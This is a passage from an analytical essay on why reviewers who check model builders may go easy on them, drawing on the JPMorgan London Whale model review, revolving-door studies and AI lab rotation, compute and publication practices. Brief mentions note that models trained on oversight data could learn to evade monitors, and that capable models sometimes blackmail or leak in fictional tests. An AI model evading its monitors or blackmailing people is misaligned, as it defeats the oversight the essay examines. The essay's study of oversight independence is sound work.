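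The reviewers were competent enough to find some serious problems, but their challenge was not effective because they failed to get those problems corrected before the bank used the model. It is less clear why they gave way. The subcommittee blamed the haste on the traders' desire to end the breach and obtain a much lower VaR, and did not suggest that any reviewer hoped for a job in the unit. The effect of the pressure is also uncertain, because JPMorgan's task force found only "some evidence" that it had made the group work faster and perhaps overlook flaws. The case is therefore good evidence that a review can fail under pressure from the people it checks, but no evidence that career hopes caused this approval.

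### Risk managers who answered to the unit

There is better evidence that the risk managers inside the unit had weak standing. Peter Weiland had been its most senior risk officer since 2008. Drew hired him, and at first he reported to her, as the top traders did. Regulators objected, and in 2009 the bank had him report to its central chief risk officer, Barry Zubrow, and only indirectly to Drew. When the subcommittee asked Weiland whether this had made a difference in practice, he answered, "Not really." Drew still did his 2010 performance review.

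Weiland believed that his job was to describe risks and that Drew was responsible for enforcing the limits. When the portfolio began to breach its limits, he worked with traders and quants to challenge the measures or obtain exemptions. But he was following his unit's practice, in which risk managers had no part in approving trading strategies. When they had a chance to comment on the traders' 2011 performance, they raised no concerns about how the traders managed risk.

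JPMorgan's task force found that some of the unit's risk managers felt accountable first to its managers. They did not consider themselves independent enough to ask hard questions, criticise trading strategies or raise concerns effectively with the bank's central risk department. The unit's managers had been mainly responsible for hiring at least some of them. The unit's risk committee, which might have brought in other views, met only three times in 2011 and usually included nobody from outside the unit.

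One warning did come from outside the unit. In early March, the bank's quantitative research team used positions from 22 February to calculate a separate measure of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in a badly stressed market, at 99% confidence. The result was $6.3 billion, which a risk manager in the unit called "garbage". The figure was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure describes an extreme case rather than a forecast, but it indicated the danger far better than the new VaR model did. Once again, someone with useful information could not get the traders to act on it.

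### From the trading unit to chief risk officer

Irvin Goldman moved from trading to risk, the opposite of the move a validator might hope to make. He had run sales and trading for interest-rate products at Credit Suisse First Boston and then led debt capital markets at Cantor Fitzgerald. He joined JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2008 as a managing director, according to American Banker's *JPM Hires Ex-Cantor Debt Markets Chief*. The Senate report describes his first post there as portfolio manager.

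Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan's Risk Officer Fired by Cantor* (2012) reported that he later went on leave while an exchange investigated share trading at Cantor. Cantor settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the exchange did not directly accuse Goldman of misconduct. Drew brought him back in 2010 as a senior adviser. Treasury & Risk reported that he then became the unit's head of risk strategy, but the Senate subcommittee wrote that he had never held a risk management role at the bank before his promotion to chief risk officer.

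Hogan made that appointment in January 2012, according to the subcommittee, though press reports date it to February. He acted on the advice of Drew and of Zubrow, whose wife's sister was married to Goldman. In the new post Goldman reported to both Hogan and Drew. Goldman thus owed his return to the unit, and partly his promotion, to Drew, who was in charge of the trades he had to question.

That doesn't prove that he held back out of loyalty. He was learning the job while the traders built up their positions. When the bank breached its VaR limit, he asked his staff specifically what had caused the breach and how they would resolve it. But he then gave Hogan the answer that the traders favoured, a new model. JPMorgan put him on leave in May. When he left the bank, JPMorgan said that he had "behaved with integrity", according to CBS News' *New victim in JPMorgan trading scandal*.

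His appointment is a reason to doubt that trading experience makes a checker a sharper critic. He probably understood trading well, but he was new to risk management and worked closely with the unit's head. The bank could have appointed a trader with risk experience from another unit and had him report only to Hogan. He would have brought much of the same knowledge and been less dependent on the unit's head.

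Risk managers had no say in the trading strategy, so the subcommittee found little evidence that filling the post earlier, clarifying reporting lines and holding more committee meetings would have prevented it. On this view, the unit needed risk officers with the authority to stop trades, whatever their previous jobs.

### Investigating the losses and repairing the review

Much of what is known about the risk managers' attitudes comes from JPMorgan's own task force, which also had an independence problem. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes a review that management conducted with help from outside lawyers and discussed regularly with a committee of the board. A critic in Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) argued that hiring law firms didn't make such work any less biased if the bank's employees were directing it. He thought the bank was trying to limit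 the damage.

Senior managers had some incentive to blame a single unit and its risk staff, but the task force also criticised Zubrow and the bank's central risk department. Weiland's interview with the subcommittee supports the task force's main finding about the unit. The conclusion that the risk managers lacked independence is therefore fairly secure, but the task force's judgement of how much pressure affected the Model Review Group is harder to check.

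The OCC, which was outside the bank, missed the problem too. JPMorgan sent it copies of internal emails about the proposed model change, and the OCC asked no questions. In November 2012, after the losses, the OCC concluded that JPMorgan's management of its VaR models was weak and amounted to an unsafe and unsound practice.

Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the bank had since strengthened the Model Review Group, reviewed all its market VaR models and added outside experts to a risk committee, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. JPMorgan replaced the credit portfolio's old VaR model again about four months after going back to it. Bank officials told the subcommittee that this third version lowered the whole bank's VaR by 20%. The subcommittee saw this as part of a continuing pattern of lowering risk figures by changing models. It may have been right, but a more accurate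 model could also have produced a lower number.

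## Future jobs, pay and resources that depend on the builders

Career hopes played no visible part in JPMorgan's failed model review, but they may matter elsewhere. The earlier example of a validator who wanted a trading job covered only how a dispute would hurt her. A reviewer who catches a serious fault may also become more employable. Whether the prospect of a job with the builders makes reviewers timid depends on which effect is larger.

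### The career cost of an objection

Suppose a reviewer at an AI lab has a chance p of getting a job with the builders, and that objecting to the release of their model would lower it to p′. The job is worth W more to her than the alternative, counting pay over the years she would hold it and whatever value she puts on status or more interesting work. A sound objection also earns her a reputation worth s, through promotion or offers from other employers. The career cost of objecting is then

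(p − p′)W − s

For illustration, if p = 0.30, p′ = 0.20 and W = $500,000, the lower chance of getting the job costs her 0.10 × $500,000 = $50,000. If the reputation is worth $20,000, she loses $30,000 on balance by objecting. If it is worth $80,000, she gains $30,000, and ambition gives her a reason to object.

Reputation helps the reviewer only if a potential employer finds out that she was right. Suppose her objection would be worth $80,000 if other employers knew about it, but there is only a one-in-four chance that they ever will. Her expected gain falls to $20,000, and objecting costs her $30,000 again. If the builders quietly fix the fault, she may also have no proof that anything would have gone wrong.

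The formula assumes that builders hold an objection against the reviewer who made it. But a manager may want her on his team because she saved him from an embarrassing release, in which case p′ is higher than p and she gains twice. The formula also treats objecting as all or nothing, whereas a reviewer can soften a sentence or stop looking a day early, perhaps without anyone else noticing.

Economists have tested both possibilities in occupations where people often go to work for those they check.

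### Leniency towards a future employer

Rating agencies such as Moody's employ analysts to judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and borrowers sometimes hire those analysts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Because a company may deserve a high rating, they used a difference-in-differences design, which tested whether the departing analyst's ratings rose relative to other agencies' ratings before the move.

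The analysts did inflate their future employers' ratings before they left. The same analysts did not appear to inflate the ratings of other companies, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation. Market measures of the companies' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative. However, the effect was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*

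Tabakovic and Wollmann found a larger effect in their study of the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Inventors mostly apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications, 63% of them successful, to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

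Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical units, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing easy applications. The difference remained when the economists controlled for how lenient each examiner was and how successful each firm was in general.

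An innocent explanation is still possible. An examiner might admire a firm's applications, approve them on merit and later apply to the firm for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms they might have hoped to join. Leaving out the firms that actually hired them, they granted 6.2–11% more patents to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer.
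- Leniency towards future employers rose when jobs were plentiful. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, which is also where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers went on to receive 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, a rough sign of lower quality.

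Admiration could explain one or two of these results, but it is hard to see why it would rise and fall with the job market. Examiners could produce the results just by trying not to annoy people they may soon ask for a job, and the economists don't claim that anyone struck a deal.

The patent data also show how a reviewer can be both biased and good at the job. Examiners who later became patent practitioners granted patents that received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, excluding patents granted to future or prospective employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann were reluctant to read much into this average but thought it should make regulators hesitate before restricting where examiners may work next.

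### Employers who reward a good critic

Moody's also rates securitised debt, which investment banks create by pooling mortgages or other loans and selling shares in the pool. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 such securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

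Kempf measured analysts' accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their initial ratings. A separate surveillance team made the corrections, so analysts had no direct way to protect their own records. She compared analysts who rated the same kind of product at the same time. Banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six peers), an increase of 5.5 percentage points from a base of about 7%.

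The banks may have hired talented analysts who would have been accurate anyway, so Kempf tried to separate talent from effort by looking at changes in the same analyst's job prospects that the analyst had not caused. One was a sudden rise in demand for investment bankers, and another was the departure of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. When an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by an estimated 38–44%. The evidence from departures is less convincing than the evidence from demand, because colleagues who leave may pass on knowledge as well as contacts.

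In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) explained the incentive with a simple hiring rule. A bank cannot directly observe an analyst's talent or effort, so it hires those whose measured accuracy passes a certain threshold. An analyst will work harder as long as the improvement in her chances is worth the effort. The incentive is strongest when banks hire half the analysts, because extra effort is then most likely to change whether she is hired. In Kempf's data, banks hired about 7% of analysts in a given period, so more hiring should have led to more effort. The rule also implies that, at any given hiring rate, analysts have less reason to work harder when the measure of accuracy is noisy, because hiring then depends more on luck.

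A bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about one of its deals, but optimism did not improve her chances with banks in general. The 2017 draft suggests why accuracy usually mattered more: analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon afterwards by a bank whose products they weren't rating as by one whose products they were.

Kempf compared analysts with their colleagues, so these results are less reassuring than they look. A job market can reward the sharpest critics in an organisation that is much too lenient as a whole, and agencies rated many of these securities far too highly in the years before the financial crisis.

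Law firms also seem to value toughness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Because 93% of the cases settled, the researchers could not judge toughness by how often the SEC won. They measured the damages it collected, whether its lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

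Lawyers who left for private practice had obtained higher damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases were no more or less likely than other lawyers' to lead to criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms with a lot of SEC work. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range for SEC work, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive.

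There were also a few signs of favours. On some measures, lawyers bound for these specialist firms enforced the rules less strongly if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also looked for an effect of past jobs in a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were not systematically softer or tougher. That is mildly encouraging for labs that recruit reviewers from among builders, although lawyers from private practice seldom have to judge their own former team's work.

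The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC brought. An SEC lawyer who wanted to please a law firm could have done so more safely by not opening a case against its client. The researchers looked for indirect evidence in cases that drew heavy press attention, where the SEC had less freedom to do nothing, and found no difference in outcomes. But they could not observe the cases lawyers dropped.

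The evidence on bank regulators is broader but less precise. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators and traced their moves over 25 years. More regulators left for the private sector in periods and states with more of the most severe enforcement orders, such as those suspending a bank's deposit insurance. Even more people joined the regulators at these times. If banks gave jobs in return for leniency, fewer regulators should have left for the private sector when enforcement was strict.

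Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which new rules raise the market value of the people who have learned them. That would create a different bias by giving regulators a reason to favour complicated rules. But the CVs don't link any regulator's decisions to a later employer. Banks facing strict orders need help complying, so they might hire more former regulators even if each one had been lenient with his own future employer. The economists called their test somewhat naïve and said it could not rule out such leniency.

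### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they look at different decisions. In the 2017 draft, Kempf points out that researchers tend to find favours when they look at a checker's dealings with the firm that later hires her. When they look at all of her work, or at moves to an industry in general, they tend to find that toughness or accuracy helps her career. Both results can be true of the same person. The patent examiners and Moody's analysts who moved on did better work than their peers on average, but their work was worse or more generous when a likely employer was involved.

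Whether toughness hurts a regulator's job prospects also depends on whether it hurts the potential employer. A patent firm loses directly when an examiner rejects its application. A law firm loses little when the SEC brings a strong case against one of its clients, and may even earn more in fees. It can therefore admire the SEC lawyer who beat it and hire her to help future clients.

Employers can also judge some reviewers' work more easily than others'. Anyone could look up a Moody's analyst's ratings and see how often the agency later had to change them, so an employer who wanted an accurate analyst could find one. A law firm that wants a good patent examiner has much less to go on, apart from how pleasant the examiner was to deal with. The cover sheet on each Patent Office letter names the examiner, so the firm knows at once who made the decision, but the patent's quality becomes apparent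 only through citations over the following years, when most of these examiners have already left.

This explanation is plausible, but the five studies cannot confirm it because they cover different jobs and periods and use different measures. The closest comparison is between the two groups of rating analysts, but they differed in what they rated as well as in whom they joined.

### What carries over to AI labs

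A lab reviewer who hopes to join the builders is in the position where researchers most often find favours. She is checking the model of the people who might hire her. They learn of an objection immediately, but whether it was sound may remain unclear for years, and no surveillance team later corrects her verdict in public. If the lab holds the model back, nobody finds out whether she was right. If it releases the model anyway and no disaster follows, she may have been wrong or the lab may have been lucky.

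Employers outside the lab see even less, because labs publish test results as the work of whole teams and rarely reveal who objected to a release. In the formula, W and the fall from p to p′ depend on people who know all about the objection, but much of s depends on people who have probably never heard of it. This suggests that labs will see more of the patent examiners' problem and less of the benefit that Kempf found.

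Several things could weaken a reviewer's incentive to please the builders. Builders can judge a reviewer's technical work better than a law firm can judge an examiner's, and may respect someone who finds a real fault. A reviewer can also look for work at a rival lab, as several have done. Like a bank whose products an analyst wasn't rating, the rival has no reason to resent the reviewer's objections and some reason to want her skill. Finally, W may be fairly small. The examiners could raise their pay by half or more, whereas lab reviewers may already be well paid, as the salary advertised for OpenAI's head of Preparedness suggests. A well-paid reviewer might still envy the builders their status or interesting work, but money would tempt her less.

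Group decisions may limit individual favours. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive and argued that one lawyer cannot easily be lenient, because several people work on a case and several levels of managers review it. They worried more about the heads of divisions, who set priorities and increasingly came from the private sector. At the Patent Office, in contrast, supervisors had little time to do more than sign off junior examiners' decisions.

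When several reviewers test a model and a group considers the results, one lenient member does less harm, as at the SEC, unless the others hope for the same jobs. But the manager who decides which dangers to test for, and what score counts as a pass, has the kind of influence that worried Cox and Thomas. If the manager leaves out a test, the omission is as hard to spot afterwards as an SEC decision not to bring a case.

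No comparable study of lab reviewers seems to exist. A lab could attempt one privately, since it knows who reviewed each model, what they recommended and who later joined the builders. But even a large lab has far fewer reviewers than the SEC study had lawyers, so its study would probably miss an effect as small as the one among corporate rating analysts.

### Equity and promotion

Reviewers depend on their employer even if they never want to change jobs. Labs pay their staff partly in equity, which rises and falls in value with the company. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million in equity and her objection delays a release, cutting the company's value by 0.5%. She loses $10,000. If there is an even chance that leadership will accept her objection, her expected loss from raising it is $5,000.

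That is much less than the $50,000 that losing the chance of a job cost her in the earlier example, though both figures are based on invented numbers. But her colleagues hold equity too. If 3,000 of them have $2 million each, the same delay costs them $30 million in total, and some of them work beside her. Bank regulators worried little about bonuses tied to the whole bank's results, but a lab's value depends on a few models, and she can delay one of them.

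Equity can also encourage caution. Suppose that releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, exactly what the delay would cost her. If the risk is any greater, her equity favours objecting. Her shares therefore give her a good reason to prevent scandals, but because they reflect only harm to the company, that reason doesn't grow with the size of a catastrophe. If a model helped someone to kill thousands of people, the most she could lose on her shares is $2 million, which she could also lose in an ordinary bankruptcy.

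Promotion may be a stronger influence, because managers can direct it at one person. Evidence again comes from Moody's, which is paid by the companies it rates, and those companies dislike low ratings. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (2016), Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues found that analysts who were accurate but not overly negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. In a later version (2019), they reported that accurate analysts were also less likely to leave. Analysts who downgraded companies more often, or gave lower ratings than a statistical model predicted, were less likely to be promoted and more likely to leave. Moody's was also more likely to assign a new analyst to a company after a downgrade.

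Some of the harsher analysts may have deserved to miss promotion, since excessive pessimism is also an error. But Moody's seemed to penalise analysts whose downgrades caused large falls in the market too, even though a large fall could mean the analyst had told investors something important. Kisgen and colleagues concluded that the agency was balancing accuracy against its clients' wishes.

A lab that depends on its builders could do the same without any written policy. It might promote a reviewer who finds real faults and explains them tactfully over one who finds as many but delays two launches. OpenAI's leadership decides each year whether to keep the Safety Advisory Group's members, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it has ever dropped one for objecting too often.

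### Computing power and access to the model

Reviewers also need computing power, and builders want the same chips to train the next model. A lab can weaken a review by limiting the reviewers' computing power, without rejecting any of their findings. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 200. A reviewer with only enough computing power for 100 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, so she may honestly report that she found nothing. With 1,000 runs, her chance of seeing it is over 99%.

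The best-known dispute over chips involved OpenAI's Superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The wording might mean 5% a year, if the total were spread evenly. The pledge was also based on what OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company tripled its supply, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

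Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His account agrees with that of Fortune's sources, but they may also have been unhappy former employees.

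This is good evidence that safety staff could not make the company keep a public promise. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because Superalignment did research rather than approve models. A shortage doesn't prove hostility either, since product teams were also competing for scarce chips. But a team that has to ask for chips every month has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the people who allocate them.

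Reviewers also depend on builders for access to the model. Builders decide when a version is ready to test, and they know what they have changed since the last one. A reviewer who gets a version late has to leave tests out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess some models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the paper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may have made some tests much faster, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to automate a test for.

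### Permission to publish and to criticise

Publishing is the most obvious way for a reviewer to earn a reputation, because it lets other employers judge her work for themselves. But her company decides what she may publish. Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He accepted that a company needs some limits, but thought OpenAI's had become too strict for him.

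In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and often required researchers to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Such rules protect commercial secrets and may keep attackers from learning how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they also let a company delay work that embarrasses it. In the earlier example, a sound objection brings a career gain of $30,000 if other employers are certain to hear of it. If blocking a paper cuts that chance to one in four, the gain becomes a loss of $30,000.

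OpenAI once went further and restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and barred them from mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million. This incentive could therefore be far larger than the few thousand dollars a delayed release might cost a reviewer.

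Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. But the threat could have worked without being carried out, because people who kept quiet gave the company no reason to act on it. It is impossible to know how many kept quiet because of the threat.

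Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Former staff of both companies still may not disclose confidential information. A reviewer who leaves can therefore say she thought a release was unsafe, but she usually cannot publish the test results that would show whether she was right.

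## Rotation and the review of one's own work

The reviewers discussed so far might join the builders later. A reviewer on rotation comes from the builders, reviews models for a set period and then goes back. Rotation gives a lab reviewers who know how its models were built, but they may have to judge their own work.

Suppose the researcher described earlier, who devised a way to make a model refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, finishes the method in March and moves to release review in June for a year. In October the builders submit a model they trained with her method, and their case for release relies on its refusals. The following June she returns to her old team.

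Loyalty matters as soon as she moves. The people who submit models to her are former colleagues, and she may know how hard they worked to meet a deadline. That can make her more lenient about every part of a model, including parts she didn't work on. Self-review begins in October, when judging the model's refusals also means judging her own method. She presumably thinks the method works, and she will probably test for the failures she thought of while designing it. Her expected return matters all year, but most in the spring, when delaying a launch may annoy the person who is about to become her manager again.

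If she recused herself from assessing refusals, she would no longer be reviewing her own work, but she would still be judging her friends' work on the rest of the model and going back to them in June.

### Transfers, rotations and mixed jobs

If she moved to review permanently, she would not have to protect her chances of returning to the building team, and her old friendships there might fade. She would still be reviewing her own work for as long as the builders used her method, which could be several models. She may also become less useful as she becomes more independent, because training methods change quickly and her knowledge would go out of date, perhaps within a year or two.

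A fixed rotation keeps her knowledge current, and its effect on her career depends on the terms. If the lab guarantees her old job whatever she decides, she can't lose it by objecting, although her colleagues might still give her duller projects. If her return depends on a manager's approval, she has more to lose than someone who has never worked there. If the job is again worth an extra $500,000 to her and her chance of returning falls from 0.9 to 0.6, that costs her $150,000, three times the loss in the earlier example.

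Someone who builds and reviews at the same time never has to worry about going back to a building role. She has the most current knowledge, but her loyalty to the builders and her stake in the method are permanent.

Anthropic carried out something like a fixed rotation in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer.

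These people were mainly strengthening defences rather than judging releases, so they probably ran little risk of reviewing their own work. The exit criteria were a sensible precaution, since a fixed end date would have let teams leave with the work unfinished. But the criteria also gave anyone eager to return a reason to declare the work done, and Anthropic did not say who decided whether a team had met them.

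Jobs that combine training models and testing them seem to be more common. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that creates methods and data for training AI agents and builds the tests that "measure whether our interventions work". Applicants don't need a background in safety, and the person hired will work closely with the capabilities staff. The person hired for Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* role will likewise develop training techniques, maintain the tests of whether models are honest and harmless, and help put the improvements into production models.

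Researchers normally test their own methods, and could hardly improve them otherwise. The advertisements also describe what people will work on rather than who approves a release. Self-testing becomes a problem if a lab uses a researcher's results in its case for release and nobody else repeats the tests.

The results of checking can also be used to build models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that supervises deployed AI systems and trains future models on the resulting data, including records of human interventions. This could make the next model safer, but it could also teach the model what its supervisors look for, which would make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. When Anthropic added a monitor to some of its training in summer 2026, it modified the monitor to avoid encouraging the model to evade it.

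### Why the boundary is blurred

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research into how to teach a model what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. But people who compare two answers tend to prefer the more correct and useful one, so training on their choices also makes a better product. Anthropic now recruits researchers to improve the method's reward models, which stand in for the human judges, and expects the work to improve both capabilities and safety. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a safety team whose goal is to build "safer, more capable base models".

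Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety tests overlap with tests of general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a capability score. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (here 71%). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

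| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

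For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this measure, TruthfulQA was as much a test of general ability as the tests that labs use for that purpose. QuALITY comes from research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are better than their supervisors at a task. Ren and colleagues complained that researchers increasingly used the term for work on making models better at mathematics.

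They called it "safetywashing" when a lab presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may be safer, and Ren and colleagues accepted that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. The 26 models also ranged from tiny to very large, which probably made the correlations higher than they would be among a few leading models of similar ability. Still, the figures show that a better score alone is poor evidence that a safety method worked.

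A reviewer who used to build models may have to evaluate a method she developed. Suppose the last model scored 60% on a truthfulness test and the new one, which is larger and uses her method, scores 70%. Her method may account for all ten points or for none. To find out, the lab would have to train the new model again without the method, at least on a smaller scale. That takes computing power, and she has less reason to request the extra training run than a reviewer who had no part in the method.

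More recent work suggests that the overlap depends heavily on how researchers calculate a score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. A model's average accuracy across safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with its general knowledge, but the share of safe records that it recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get a headline score of 0.69 on the test, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

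A reviewer who picks the measure can change the result without changing the data, and someone who developed a method may sincerely prefer the measure on which it scores well. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, so the exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them.

More capable models are safer in some tests and less safe in others. In Wang and colleagues' data, models with more knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally planned long computer tasks more safely, though capability alone did not make them safe. A lab could not settle the matter by listing "safety" methods and "capability" methods separately, because the same method may belong on both lists.

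### Companies that rotate internal auditors

The closest evidence on rotation comes from internal audit, the department that checks a company's own accounts and controls. Many companies use it as a training ground where future managers spend a few years before promotion. *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014), a doctoral dissertation, reviews surveys whose estimates of the share of companies that rotate auditors this way range from 23% to 65%.

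Some companies rotate even the head of internal audit. According to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013), rotating heads typically come from the finance department and return to it after three to five years, so the chief financial officer may be both their former and their next boss. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, preferred them to move to a different part of the company afterwards.

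*The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) examined how outside auditors respond when a company uses its internal audit department as a training ground. Outside auditors can rely partly on internal auditors' work, but must do more themselves if they trust it less. Company records showed that they charged higher fees to clients that used internal audit this way. In an experiment, outside auditors rated internal auditors in such departments as less objective but no less competent, so doubts about ability can't explain the result. This evidence concerns trust rather than missed errors, but it comes from professionals who knew the work well.

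Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, came closer to measuring the harm. They first interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. They then tested what they had learned on company data and found that companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower-quality financial reports than those that did not.

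The difference was smaller where the department's leadership or supervision stayed the same, where the audit committee watched the department closely, and where management oversaw and directed its work. The last finding is surprising if the problem is that auditors want to please managers, but it makes more sense if inexperience is part of the problem, because rotating auditors tend to leave when they have just learned the job. Companies with careless accounts may also be more inclined to treat auditing as a stepping stone, so rotation may not have caused the whole difference.

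Experiments can separate the effect of hoping for promotion from the effect of inexperience. Eller describes one by Rose and colleagues, in which internal auditors who expected a senior management job were more likely to agree with an aggressive accounting policy that managers favoured. In another, Hoos and colleagues gave a case to 88 internal auditors from the gaming industry. Auditors in a training-ground department made more favourable investment recommendations, and gave lower estimates of risk when they reported to management rather than to the audit committee.

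In his own experiment, Eller wrote four versions of a fraud case, varying whether the company used internal audit as a training ground and whether the fraud amounted to 1% or 30% of its net income. The internal auditors who took part thought the fraud was less likely to be reported to a superior in the training-ground versions. The size of the fraud did not affect that judgement. They also thought a large fraud was less urgent to report at a training-ground company than at the other company, and about as urgent as a small one.

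The reason is less clear. Participants in every version believed strongly that the auditor had a duty to report, so Eller favoured the economic explanation that auditors know their duty but respond to the incentive. However, if participants were weighing up a career, they should have expected reporting a large fraud to have worse consequences for the auditor at a training-ground company, and they did not. Perhaps the prospect of promotion made them see the fraud differently without any calculation. They were also judging a written case, and people may behave differently when they find a real fraud.

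Some differences between AI labs and these companies make rotation riskier at labs, while another may make it more useful. A big corporation can promote an auditor into dozens of departments, most of which she has never criticized, whereas a lab reviewer on rotation goes back to a small group whose model she has just assessed. A company also has to pay an outside auditor, who can do more checking when the internal auditors seem weak, and a lab may have no equivalent. However, a builder who moves into review may know more about the model than the permanent reviewers do, while a rotating auditor is often a newcomer still learning the business.

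These studies also deal mostly with where auditors are going rather than what they did before, so they support worries about the expected return much better than worries about self-review. Under the profession's rules, new internal auditors must wait at least a year before checking activities they used to perform. A one-year rule at a lab would bar the researcher in the example from assessing her method throughout her rotation.

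Rotation can also help with recruitment. Eller cites an experiment by Burton and colleagues in which a training-ground programme made internal audit jobs more attractive to experienced candidates. Banks that offered validators dead-end jobs had trouble attracting them. A lab that promised model builders they could return to their old work might persuade some excellent ones to spend a year in review, even if none of them would agree to leave model building for good.

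### What a former builder can find or miss

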